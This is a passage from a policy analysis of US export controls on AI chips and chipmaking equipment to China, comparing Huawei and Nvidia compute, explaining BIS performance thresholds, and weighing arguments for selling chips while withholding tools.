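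All of these forecasts rely heavily on one company's experience, and China has advantages that ASML did not. It knows which approach worked, so it can skip xenon, for example, which ASML tried before settling on tin. It has hired former ASML engineers, hacked ASML more than once, and can pay for development without waiting for a customer. Low and colleagues also think that increasingly capable AI could speed up the software, simulation and experiments, and count this among the largest uncertainties in their forecast dates. ASML, however, had Zeiss, the laser maker Trumpf, and three of the world's best chipmakers helping to fund and test its machines. China's suppliers have less experience, and they have barely begun work on the photoresists that EUV requires.

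A Chinese EUV machine in commercial use before 2030 would be a surprise by any of these estimates. Nothing reported in 2026 gives much reason to rank the denial of EUV machines to China lower. For someone who expects the decisive years for AI to come before 2030, it hardly matters how long the denial lasts after that. They would need to know how many AI chips China can make in the meantime with the DUV machines it already has.

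## The case for putting AI chips first

China's existing chipmaking machines produce far fewer AI chips than its companies want. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. People who rank chip controls first start from this shortage. A Chinese AI company that wants much more compute next year cannot get it from Huawei, whatever machines SMIC buys in the meantime, so its only quick option is American-designed chips.

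Anthropic's policy paper *2028* calls chips the most important ingredient in developing AI and the US controls on them "incredibly successful". Anthropic makes the Claude models and competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in limiting their supply of chips. McGuire has no such interest and ranks equipment first, but has produced some of the best evidence for putting chips first. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

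Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the output of an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. An H200 performs as many operations per second as an H100, so selling China three million H200s would add three million H100-equivalents. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a chip-by-chip count in ChinaTalk, put China's entire stock at 2.8 million, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. One year of sales could therefore double it. Sales would probably not exceed that level, since three million H200s would cost $90 billion at an assumed $30,000 each. By comparison, Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Kyle Chan's April 2026 testimony to the House Select Committee on the CCP.

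A buyer can put a finished chip to work soon after it arrives. A lithography machine takes longer to be useful, because engineers must install and tune it, the fab then needs months to finish its wafers, and the processors must still be packaged with memory. By then, a chip bought at the same time may have helped train several models, which may in turn speed up work on their successors. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimated that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The speedup is roughly the square root of the compute ratio, because researchers cannot run everything in parallel.

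But chips also lose their importance quickly, while a lithography machine delivered today would still be printing new chips in three years. Epoch AI found that the world's new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. At that rate, a shipment equal to 10 percent of the capacity the world installs this quarter would equal 0.6 percent of what it installs in a quarter three years from now.

### How the rules measure a chip

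BIS classifies AI chips mainly by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip could theoretically perform each second. In each one, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. AI models consist largely of these calculations. Manufacturers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the TPP formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2. The figure advertised on a datasheet already includes this doubling, so multiplying it by the bit length gives the TPP. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, BIS uses the one that gives the highest TPP.

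Nvidia also advertises higher speeds for "sparse" calculations, which require at least two of every four consecutive values to be zero (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). BIS uses the "dense" speed instead.

An H200 performs 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It runs at half that speed with 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

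The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimetres. It stops a company from avoiding the TPP limit by selling a powerful processor as several small ones.

Under the October 2023 rules, a chip falls in the top tier if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A lower tier covers chips with either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications for China case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It still presumes denial for chips above either limit.

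The calculation for three Nvidia chips, using published specifications and approximate die areas, is as follows:

| | H20 | H200 | B200 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 8-bit operations, trillions a second | 296 | 1,979 | 4,500 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 36,000 |
| Silicon area, mm² | 814 | 814 | about 1,600 |
| Performance density | 2.9 | 19.4 | about 22 |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes a second | 4,000 | 4,800 | 8,000 |
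| Under the 2023 thresholds | Below both tiers | Top tier | Top tier |
| Under the 2026 review line | Below | Below | Above on both measures |

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the 2023 rules. The chip falls below the lower tier's thresholds by 32 points of TPP, or about 1 percent, and by 0.3 on density. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* in August 2025 that Nvidia had "maxed out" the one specification the rules did not restrict, memory bandwidth. The government restricted the H20 in April 2025 by writing to chip companies directly, without changing the published thresholds.

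The 2026 line allows much more powerful chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the change would cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times, a 6.7-fold reduction that matches the ratio of the H200's TPP to the H20's. Nvidia's best chips have doubled their 16-bit performance every 1.43 years. At that pace, if BIS leaves the line where it is, the gap would widen again to about 15 times in three years.

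Newer chips also complicate the calculations because some are disproportionately fast with 4-bit numbers. The Institute for Progress (IFP) objected to selling China the B30A, a proposed cut-down Blackwell chip, because it would be more than 12 times as powerful as the H20 and more than 18 times the US thresholds. Both figures are consistent with a TPP of about 30,000 and a threshold of 1,600. That TPP would make the B30A too powerful for case-by-case review even under the looser 2026 limit.

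### Huawei against Nvidia

In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview from autumn 2025, McGuire compared Nvidia and Huawei by multiplying the quality of their chips by the quantity. Nvidia's best chip was about four times as powerful as an H100, while Huawei's best, the Ascend 910C, was on paper slightly worse than an H100. Huawei planned to follow the 910C with chips that were weaker in some respects. From both companies' roadmaps, McGuire expected Nvidia's chip of late 2027 to have 26 times the performance of Huawei's.

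Later estimates support that last point. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that a new building with about 76,000 of the newer Ascend 950DT chips would add 37,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.49 per chip, compared with 0.76 for a 910C. Somala and Bye (2026) report in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei has since brought its roadmap forward, but they still expect its total output of compute to be about 25 times smaller than Nvidia's.

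It is harder to establish how many chips Huawei can make. The Commerce Department said that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, whereas SemiAnalysis estimated 805,000. McGuire's CFR paper assumed 800,000 in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, and found that Huawei would still produce only 5, 4 and 2 percent as much compute as Nvidia in those years. CFR described the 800,000 figure as double the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis's estimate was slightly higher, so the assumption for 2025 was less generous to Huawei than it sounded. Still, Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is almost the same as the paper's, and Epoch thinks Huawei's share could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 without foreign memory.

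McGuire calculated that Huawei would need to make about 200 million chips to match Nvidia in 2027. If 30 percent of the processors worked and 75 percent of those survived packaging, this would take 11 million wafers, or nearly two-thirds of TSMC's annual output. At the end of 2024, SMIC's 7 nm lines were producing a few hundred thousand wafers a year.

### How much compute each country has

Nvidia sells to the whole world and Huawei mostly to China, so the gap between the companies exaggerates the gap between the countries. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* gives one of the smaller estimates of the national gap. It used SemiAnalysis data to project that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators and China 4.6 million. The paper also gives the Chinese total as 4.8 million, but the components it lists add up to 4.6 million: 790,000 A800s and H800s, 1.9 million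 H20s and similar chips, and 1.9 million Ascends.

Counting chips this way treats an H20 as equal to a B200, although an H20 has only 0.15 times the total processing performance (TPP) of an H100. Even if every A800 and H800 counts as a full H100 and every Ascend as a 910C, the Chinese total is about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, close to ChinaTalk's 2.8 million.

Chinese figures suggest a somewhat lower number. The research firm Trivium China (2026) reported in May that Inner Mongolia had 277 exaflops of AI compute, about 17 percent of the national total. That implies roughly 1,600 exaflops nationwide, or 1.6 million H100-equivalents if the figure refers to 16-bit operations.

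| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Number of accelerators, projected for the end of 2025; no smuggled chips | US 14.3 million, China 4.6 million |
| Epoch AI | Compute owned by Chinese companies at the end of 2025; no smuggled chips | Just over 5 percent of the world total |
| ChinaTalk | Compute in China, chip by chip | About one-eighth of the world total |
| Epoch AI | Where compute has ended up since 2022, from customs records and Chinese production (October 2026) | US 72 percent, China about 10 percent |
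| Parrack | US compute against Chinese compute (October 2026) | 9 to 1 |

The newest estimates put US compute at seven to nine times China's. Dan Wang also used a ratio of seven in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026. These analysts may be relying on some of the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Smuggling is the largest uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, which would be about a third of China's total compute.

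### Horinger and the largest data centres

CSIS argued that the right measure is whether China can put enough compute in one place for one lab to match the Americans, not national totals. It thought China could probably already build a cluster of 100,000 chips, as many as the largest US training runs used at the time, and might keep up as American clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000.

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated how much heat each building could shed, and therefore how much power its computers could use, from the type, size and number of its cooling units. They excluded one zone with few cooling towers, because AI servers need far more cooling than ordinary ones. The four remaining buildings had a combined capacity of 286 megawatts.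 Signs such as water vapour above a cooling tower and the blur of moving fans suggested that three of the four were running.

To estimate which chips were inside, Cottier and Bye used Huawei's sales over time and allowed four months between sale and installation. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents in total (90 percent range 36,000 to 141,000). Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much compute.

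Another campus in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, is probably larger than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that it has 123,000 H100-equivalents and will have 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027. CSIS was therefore right that China could build clusters of about 100,000 chips. But Epoch AI found that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the Chinese campus has only about a tenth of the compute of Colossus 2. If both trends continue, it will have about a seventh of the record in late 2027, which means China would keep pace in relative terms but remain far behind.

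China's largest data centre does not set a firm limit on what Chinese developers can train. CSIS noted reports that they already train models across several data centres, although the chips must then work together over slower connections.

### Efficient models built on less compute

The strength of Chinese models seems to conflict with the claim that compute matters so much. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) concluded that hardware limits had "not really" hindered Chinese models, since they scored about evenly with American models on benchmarks. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, found that Chinese labs were working close to the frontier despite significant compute constraints. Luong credited their open approach, in which they publish their models and wide adoption helps to improve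 the next ones.

Compute still matters when methods become more efficient, because American labs can use those methods too. Suppose one lab has 100 units of compute and another has 900, and a Chinese lab publishes a technique that makes each unit four times as productive. The two labs can now do the work of 400 and 3,600 units. The smaller lab can build models it couldn't build before, but the larger lab can still do nine times as much work.

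Chinese labs have also had more American help than the controls were supposed to allow. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) lists smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented abroad, and the outputs of American models, which Chinese labs used to train their own. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that smuggling alone brought more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips into China. The strong performance of Chinese models is therefore poor evidence of what Chinese labs could do if the controls worked.

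Washington and the American labs moved against all three kinds of help in November 2026, which should provide a better test. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, but Wang already put the American lead at six to nine months.

The evidence so far mostly supports the sceptics on the quality of the best models. A disadvantage of seven to one or more in compute has left Chinese developers only months behind. Yet these developers say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek may not be typical in having enough money. Chan attributed the shortage of compute at Chinese labs, particularly start-ups, to both export controls and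 a lack of capital. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Lifting the controls would therefore close only part of the gap in compute, and attributing the whole gap to them overstates their importance.

### Clusters of weaker chips

Another objection is that China can make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. leonliao (*Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment*) argues that analysts should compare whole systems, because Huawei can use fast optical links, shared memory and better software to make many ordinary chips work as one. This uses more electricity, but China has plenty. Yew and Wen (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, 2026) describe a vast expansion of Chinese power generation that could help narrow the AI gap.

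McGuire accepts much of this. The government analyses McGuire worked on in 2024 and 2025 assumed that China could combine chips without losing performance. Even so, Huawei could not make enough chips. McGuire said that fitting 15,000 chips into a system is little help to a company that can build only four such systems.

The Horinger site uses about 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, so as a rough estimate, matching Colossus 2 with the same chips would take about 2.4 gigawatts and 1.5 million 910Cs. The power seems attainable, since the campus at Ulanqab is part of a planned 10-gigawatt project. Getting enough chips is the difficulty. By Cottier and Bye's figures, Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs in total by the end of March 2026, and a single Chinese equivalent of Colossus 2 would have needed more than one and a half times that number.

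Software is a further weakness. Epoch AI described the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expected developers to keep preferring Western chips for training. Some have begun to train on Chinese chips anyway, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. But TechNode (2026) reported in September that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models, and had no current plans to train on them. At Epoch AI's implied rate, these chips would provide about 78,000 H100-equivalents, slightly less than Horinger has now.

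### Training and deployment

The DeepSeek plan raises the question of what the controls should limit. Training a model takes an enormous number of operations, so TPP is a reasonable measure of a chip's value for training. Running a model for users, or inference, often depends more on memory bandwidth, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token, or small piece of text, that the model writes.

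Suppose a model requires the chip to read 50 gigabytes from memory for every token. An H20 can do that 80 times a second and an H100 only 67 times, although the H100 can perform nearly seven times as many operations per second. If the chip serves many users at once, it can use each read for all of them, and the H100's faster arithmetic matters more. Still, a chip that is poor for training can be very good for inference.

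The comparison between American and Chinese supply depends on how chips are measured. Heim pointed out that selling a million H20s would give China five times as many chips as Huawei could make in 2025, based on the government's estimate of 200,000. The two supplies would be about equal in operations, at roughly 150,000 H100-equivalents each if all of Huawei's chips were 910Cs, but the H20s would provide more than six times as much memory bandwidth. A ban on H20s is therefore far more important for limiting deployment than for limiting training.

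Training and inference are also becoming harder to limit separately. Reasoning models generate long chains of tokens before they answer, and developers use existing models to generate training data for new ones. Heim therefore doubted that the government could design a rule that would stop only large training runs, and cared more about limiting the number of chips sold than their quality.

There is some direct evidence that compute limits deployment in China. After releasing its R1 model in early 2025, DeepSeek had to restrict access to its paid service, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. An executive at Tencent's cloud business warned that shortages could slow the adoption of AI or make it more expensive. However, AI Frontiers cited media reports that as many as 80 percent of China's AI chips were sitting idle. This may be due more to the chips' owners than to weak demand,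 since state-owned companies had built many of the data centres and run them badly. DeepSeek's order for 160,000 chips to serve its users is hard to explain if compute for inference is abundant.

There is better evidence that chip controls limit how widely China can deploy AI models than that they limit how good those models are. Parrack thinks deployment may also matter more than quality. If the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many, as workers in the economy or as defenders against cyberattacks.

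Outside China, chip controls restrict deployment much less. They have kept Huawei from becoming a significant supplier of AI data centres abroad, and CFR warned that large sales of H200s would help Chinese companies build data centres there. But Bresnick (2026) observed in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that Chinese models are already spreading through American chips and cloud services. Because Chinese labs publish their models, a foreign company can download one and run it on legally bought Nvidia chips. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies to compute provided to companies headquartered in China, so it does not seem to prevent this.

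## The case for selling chips while withholding tools

McGuire ranks equipment first but would still keep AI chips from China. Others accept the ranking but argue that if China cannot make good chips without Western machines, the United States can safely sell it some. The United States may even gain from the sales, because a country that can buy chips has less reason to learn to make them.

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst who has lived on and off in Taipei for over two decades, proposed selling China chips while withholding chipmaking tools in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* in February 2025. Later that year, the Trump administration began doing something similar on a smaller scale. It allowed Nvidia to sell China first the H20 and then the more powerful H200, while continuing to deny China EUV machines, a restriction Sacks had ranked above every other chip control.

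### Thompson's proposal

Thompson's main concern was Taiwan. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors and the ones Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design for themselves, so a war over the island could cripple the American AI industry. China had long needed TSMC too, which gave it a reason to leave Taiwan alone. When the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, Thompson had warned that this would weaken the deterrent. By 2025 Chinese companies were getting by with SMIC's factories, Huawei's Ascend chips and unusually efficient models.

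Thompson therefore wanted to let Chinese companies, including Huawei, order chips from TSMC and buy Nvidia's best processors, perhaps as part of a wider agreement with Beijing. He expected Huawei to keep using SMIC, but for fewer chips and with less urgency. If ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek could buy the best Nvidia hardware, they would have less reason to help build an alternative to CUDA, the software platform for programming Nvidia's chips.

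Thompson would also close the loopholes in the equipment controls, which he thought had mostly failed because China was such a large market for American toolmakers. Without better tools, SMIC would fall further behind TSMC, and Chinese chip designers would have to keep going to Taiwan. Most others who put equipment first do so to limit China's compute, whereas Thompson accepted that his plan would "unleash China in terms of AI".

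The rest of Thompson's plan would make the United States less dependent on Taiwan. Washington would subsidise American fabs for older chips, and their equipment orders would replace some of the toolmakers' lost Chinese sales. It would also help Intel become a leading-edge manufacturer for other companies. Intel would hand its processor business to Broadcom or Qualcomm in return for guaranteed orders, and the government would subsidise Nvidia chips made at Intel. If Nvidia declined, the government would buy Intel's own AI chips in bulk and lend them to developers. It would also subsidise start-ups that build chips at Intel and protect models trained on American-made chips from copyright claims. These steps would take years, and China's renewed dependence on Taiwan was meant to keep the peace in the meantime.

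Thompson called some of his own ideas distasteful and even dangerous, and admitted that tighter equipment controls might push China to develop rival toolmakers. In a follow-up, also published on Stratechery, he conceded that ending the chip ban might be a mistake, but asked those who wanted a stricter ban to consider that they might be wrong too. After DeepSeek's success, he doubted that the United States could shut China out of AI. He also thought that doing so would be risky, because China might attack Taiwan before American AI became a military advantage.

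### What Nvidia and the administration argued

Nvidia's version of the argument has little to do with Taiwan. Fortune (2025) reported that Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive until November 2026, had long complained that controls would encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the market. In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), the finance chief, Colette Kress, said that to lead in AI computing, America "must win the support of every developer", including those in China.

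Nvidia would profit if Washington agreed, but the reasoning is plausible. Developers who have written their software for CUDA would have to adapt it to use Huawei's chips, so one Nvidia purchase makes the next more likely. More customers would also help Huawei find and fix the faults in its programming tools, so on this view it matters whether Nvidia keeps its large Chinese customers.

In the administration's official explanation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Kessler did not mention Huawei or explain how the sales would do this, but the wording fits Nvidia's case about software. The administration did not adopt Thompson's proposal to let Huawei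 use TSMC, the part of the plan that would tie China most directly to Taiwan. Its November 2026 rule moved in the opposite direction by giving chip factories fewer ways to show that a design from an unapproved company is not a restricted AI chip, according to Morrison Foerster.

### Three claims that can fail separately

The argument for selling chips is that sales slow the development of Chinese substitutes and preserve a dependence the United States can exploit, and that dependence on Taiwan deters war.

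Chip sales to China slow substitution only if they take customers Huawei could have supplied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese companies want 300 units of compute in a year and Huawei can make 100. If Nvidia sells them 150, Huawei still sells everything it makes, and China has 250 units instead of 100. If the companies wanted only 180 units, the same 150 from Nvidia would leave Huawei with buyers for just 30 of its 100 units.

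Even if sales did slow Huawei, they might not give Washington much leverage. Chips that have arrived in China keep working, so the United States can threaten only to withhold future shipments. That threat has some force, since a company that stops adding chips soon falls behind. But carrying it out would show buyers why depending on American chips is risky. The threat also works only if the Chinese government minds losing the chips, and it may mind much less than the companies that use them.

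On Taiwan, Thompson counted dependence on TSMC as one of several restraints, alongside military strength, wider economic ties and America's credibility. China might accept the loss of TSMC if the United States stood to lose more. Buying from Nvidia also does not necessarily mean depending on Taiwan. TSMC produced its first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in the United States in October 2025, and the more production Nvidia moves there, the less likely it is that a war would leave it without the factories to supply China. Having Intel make Nvidia's chips, as Thompson proposed, would have the same effect.

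### The H20, withdrawn and offered again

In early 2025 China was buying H20s in large numbers, and Thompson reported that DeepSeek's success had sharply increased demand. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell them there. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for the quarter, all from before that date, and a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. Nvidia said in its *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s. It had received no grace period to sell its stock.

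The government reversed course in July and began to issue licences. Fortune (2025) reported that the government announced in August that it would take 15 percent of the proceeds, but had not published a regulation requiring this by the end of the month. A few Chinese customers had licences, but Nvidia recorded no H20 sales to China that quarter. In the next quarter it sold about $50 million worth, roughly 1 percent of what it had sold before the restriction. Kress said that large orders "never materialized" because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China.

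The argument that sales preserve dependence is incomplete without an explanation of why the customers did not come back. They may have found better chips, or Beijing may have discouraged them. The sudden cutoff in April had also given both the customers and Beijing a reason to look elsewhere. Nvidia's figures don't distinguish between these explanations, but they show that Washington could not restore the old trade just by permitting it.

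### The H200 offer

On 8 December 2025, after a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. The H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance of the H20, the chip offered earlier.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, subject to several conditions:

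- US customers must not have to wait longer for their orders, and the exports must not take factory capacity that would otherwise serve them.
- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its remote users, and the exporter must list those from China and seven other places.
- An independent laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States.

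The last condition means that chips TSMC makes in Taiwan pass through the United States on their way to China, so the government can collect its 25 percent as an import tariff. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff covers chips at the same performance thresholds as the licensing rule.

Washington had approved sales to ten companies by May, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But Nvidia assumed no data-centre compute revenue from China when it forecast its first full quarter under the rule, and it was still assuming none in August.

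That month the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's US licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside mainland China. The January US rule still presumes denial of licences for Chinese companies' data centres in third countries, so the companies could not simply install the chips in a country such as Malaysia. Hong Kong was one of the few places that satisfied both governments, since it counts as China under US export rules and is outside the mainland. But according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, Hong Kong did not have enough electricity to run them.

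By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had each received only about 10,000.

Nvidia's accounts make the stockpile of 600,000 H200s hard to believe. Kress, by then interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. At $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. The sales and stockpile figures can both be right only if Nvidia sold far more in earlier quarters than it had forecast, or if many of the chips came through other channels.

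Kress also said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether shipments would resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

| Nvidia's quarter ending | US policy | Sales to China of the chip on offer | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | H20 needed a licence from 9 April | $4.6 billion | 12% |
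| July 2025 | First H20 licences in July | None | 0% |
| October 2025 | H20 licences available | About $50 million | 0.1% |
| October 2026 | H200 licences available | $2.4 billion (all licensed Hopper chips) | 2.2% |

The final percentage is based on Nvidia's reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter. The sales were small. Eighty thousand H200s would provide about as much compute as Huawei's Horinger campus, and less than 3 percent of the compute China would gain from the three million H200s in McGuire's scenario.

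### Why Beijing rationed the chips

Chinese companies wanted more Nvidia chips. By the end of October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with US export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Those orders are hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese chips had made Nvidia's unnecessary.

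The Chinese government was the main obstacle. The Information reported in July that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for running the models. Beijing was allowing Nvidia sales for training, where Huawei was weakest, and keeping the rest of the market for Chinese suppliers.

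This hurts the plan but does not entirely undermine its logic. If cheap and plentiful Nvidia chips posed no threat to Huawei, Beijing would have less reason to limit them. Its caution suggests that Chinese officials share Thompson's view that companies would choose the better foreign product and that this would hold back the domestic industry. They may have other motives, such as security fears or a wish to bargain for something better. But China has to agree to become dependent, and so far it has mostly refused. By the day the Commerce Department announced the new policy, Sacks had already said that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing the American strategy, according to a headline quoted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026).

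Thompson could object that nobody has tried his proposal. He wanted to offer Nvidia's best chips and access to TSMC, while the administration offered an ageing chip with a 25 percent charge and a long list of conditions. Beijing might find Blackwell chips harder to turn down. Sellers in China were asking more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server, so Chinese companies would press for permission to buy the chips. But a better chip would also create more of the dependence that Beijing is trying to avoid.

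### Would more sales slow Huawei?

Opponents of the sales reply that China will pursue self-reliance whether or not it can buy American chips, so selling them gives China more compute without slowing Huawei. History supports the first claim. China was trying to build its own lithography machines well before the United States restricted AI chips. Even Thompson, writing about the US action against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, observed that China was already investing heavily in chips, and he expected the restrictions to increase that commitment.

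Years of legal Nvidia sales did not prevent Huawei from growing either. CSIS projected that by the end of 2025 China would have as many Huawei Ascend chips as H20s and similar chips. Huawei might have grown faster without competition from the H20, but that competition did not keep it out of the market.

The second half of the reply, that sales do not slow Huawei, depends on whether Huawei can sell everything it makes, which it probably can at present. Its total output is tiny compared with Nvidia's, and Chinese buyers are paying triple for the H200. An imported chip therefore mostly adds to China's compute, as in the first case of the invented example.

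Tightening the equipment controls, as Thompson proposed, would make this more likely. If SMIC cannot get the machines to expand, Huawei's production stays low however many customers it has, so taking some of them away achieves little. Selling chips would do more to restrain Huawei if the equipment controls were failing and Huawei could expand to meet demand. Withholding tools therefore weakens the case for selling chips as a way to restrain Huawei. The two policies fit together better as a way to keep China buying from Taiwan, because China has to import more if it cannot expand its own production.

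Chinese toolmakers more than tripled their share of sales to Chinese fabs in the three years to 2025, while the United States and its allies were tightening their controls. This is some of the best evidence that withholding a product encourages China to replace it. But if it supports selling chips, it also suggests that stricter equipment controls would encourage China to replace foreign tools, as Thompson admitted they might.

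Selling chips to China could still slow Huawei over a longer period. Even if Huawei sells every chip it makes this year, it may invest less in new production lines if it expects Nvidia to have taken the market by the time they are ready in three years. Software also takes years to mature. But Beijing can offset the effect on investment by guaranteeing customers for Huawei, and its instructions on running models come close to doing that.

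### Evidence that would decide between the accounts

Huawei's order book would be the most direct evidence of whether selling H200s to China slows its switch to domestic chips. If Beijing let in several hundred thousand H200s and Huawei then cut prices, accumulated unsold chips or postponed new production, the sales would be slowing that switch. If Huawei kept selling everything at the same prices and expanding on schedule, the H200 sales would only be adding to China's compute. Too few H200s have arrived so far to tell.

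The software Chinese labs use would show whether dependence lasts. Labs with permission to buy H200s can train on them and run the finished models on Ascends. If they keep training on Nvidia's chips as Huawei's improve, that would support Nvidia's argument about developers. A move to training on Ascends by labs with plenty of H200s would suggest government policy matters more than familiarity with CUDA. DeepSeek's plan to run its models on Ascends, but not to train on them, does not yet favour either account, because Huawei's chips are still less suitable for training.

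The end of H200 shipments offers a test of whether losing American compute speeds up substitution, and new limits on renting chips abroad make the test stronger because they arrived at the same time. Those limits start at 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H200s, and data centres already above that level have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. If the loss does speed up substitution, Huawei's production should start to exceed earlier forecasts, such as Epoch AI's. If production instead keeps following the supply of machines and memory, the case for selling chips to restrain Huawei will look weak. Any comparison with the forecasts would have to account for new equipment that SMIC obtains in the meantime, which could raise Huawei's output even if losing Nvidia's chips made no difference.

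## The case that the controls cost more than they gain

Thompson's plan drops the chip controls and tightens those on equipment. Other critics doubt that either kind does more good than harm. They argue that each new generation of chips or chipmaking machines takes billions of dollars of research, which companies recover by selling as widely as they can. If a control closes the Chinese market to American firms, they have less to spend on the next generation. Their Chinese customers turn to Japanese, Dutch or Chinese suppliers, and those orders help pay for the rivals' research. The United States could end up with a smaller lead than it would have without the controls. Beijing may also retaliate against American companies outside the chip industry.

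### How much the critics would remove

Some critics reject the whole approach. A May 2026 opinion piece in The Washington Times called the idea that Washington could keep high-end chips out of China by decree nonsense. Foreign Policy In Focus also judged that the policy was failing, citing the growing maturity of Chinese toolmakers.

Brookings (2026) argued in February that if superintelligence is not imminent, strict chip controls may fail while shutting US suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. Its assumption that AI progress had plateaued is no longer tenable. But its reasoning shows that the critics' case is stronger in a long contest, because lost revenue weakens a company's research gradually.

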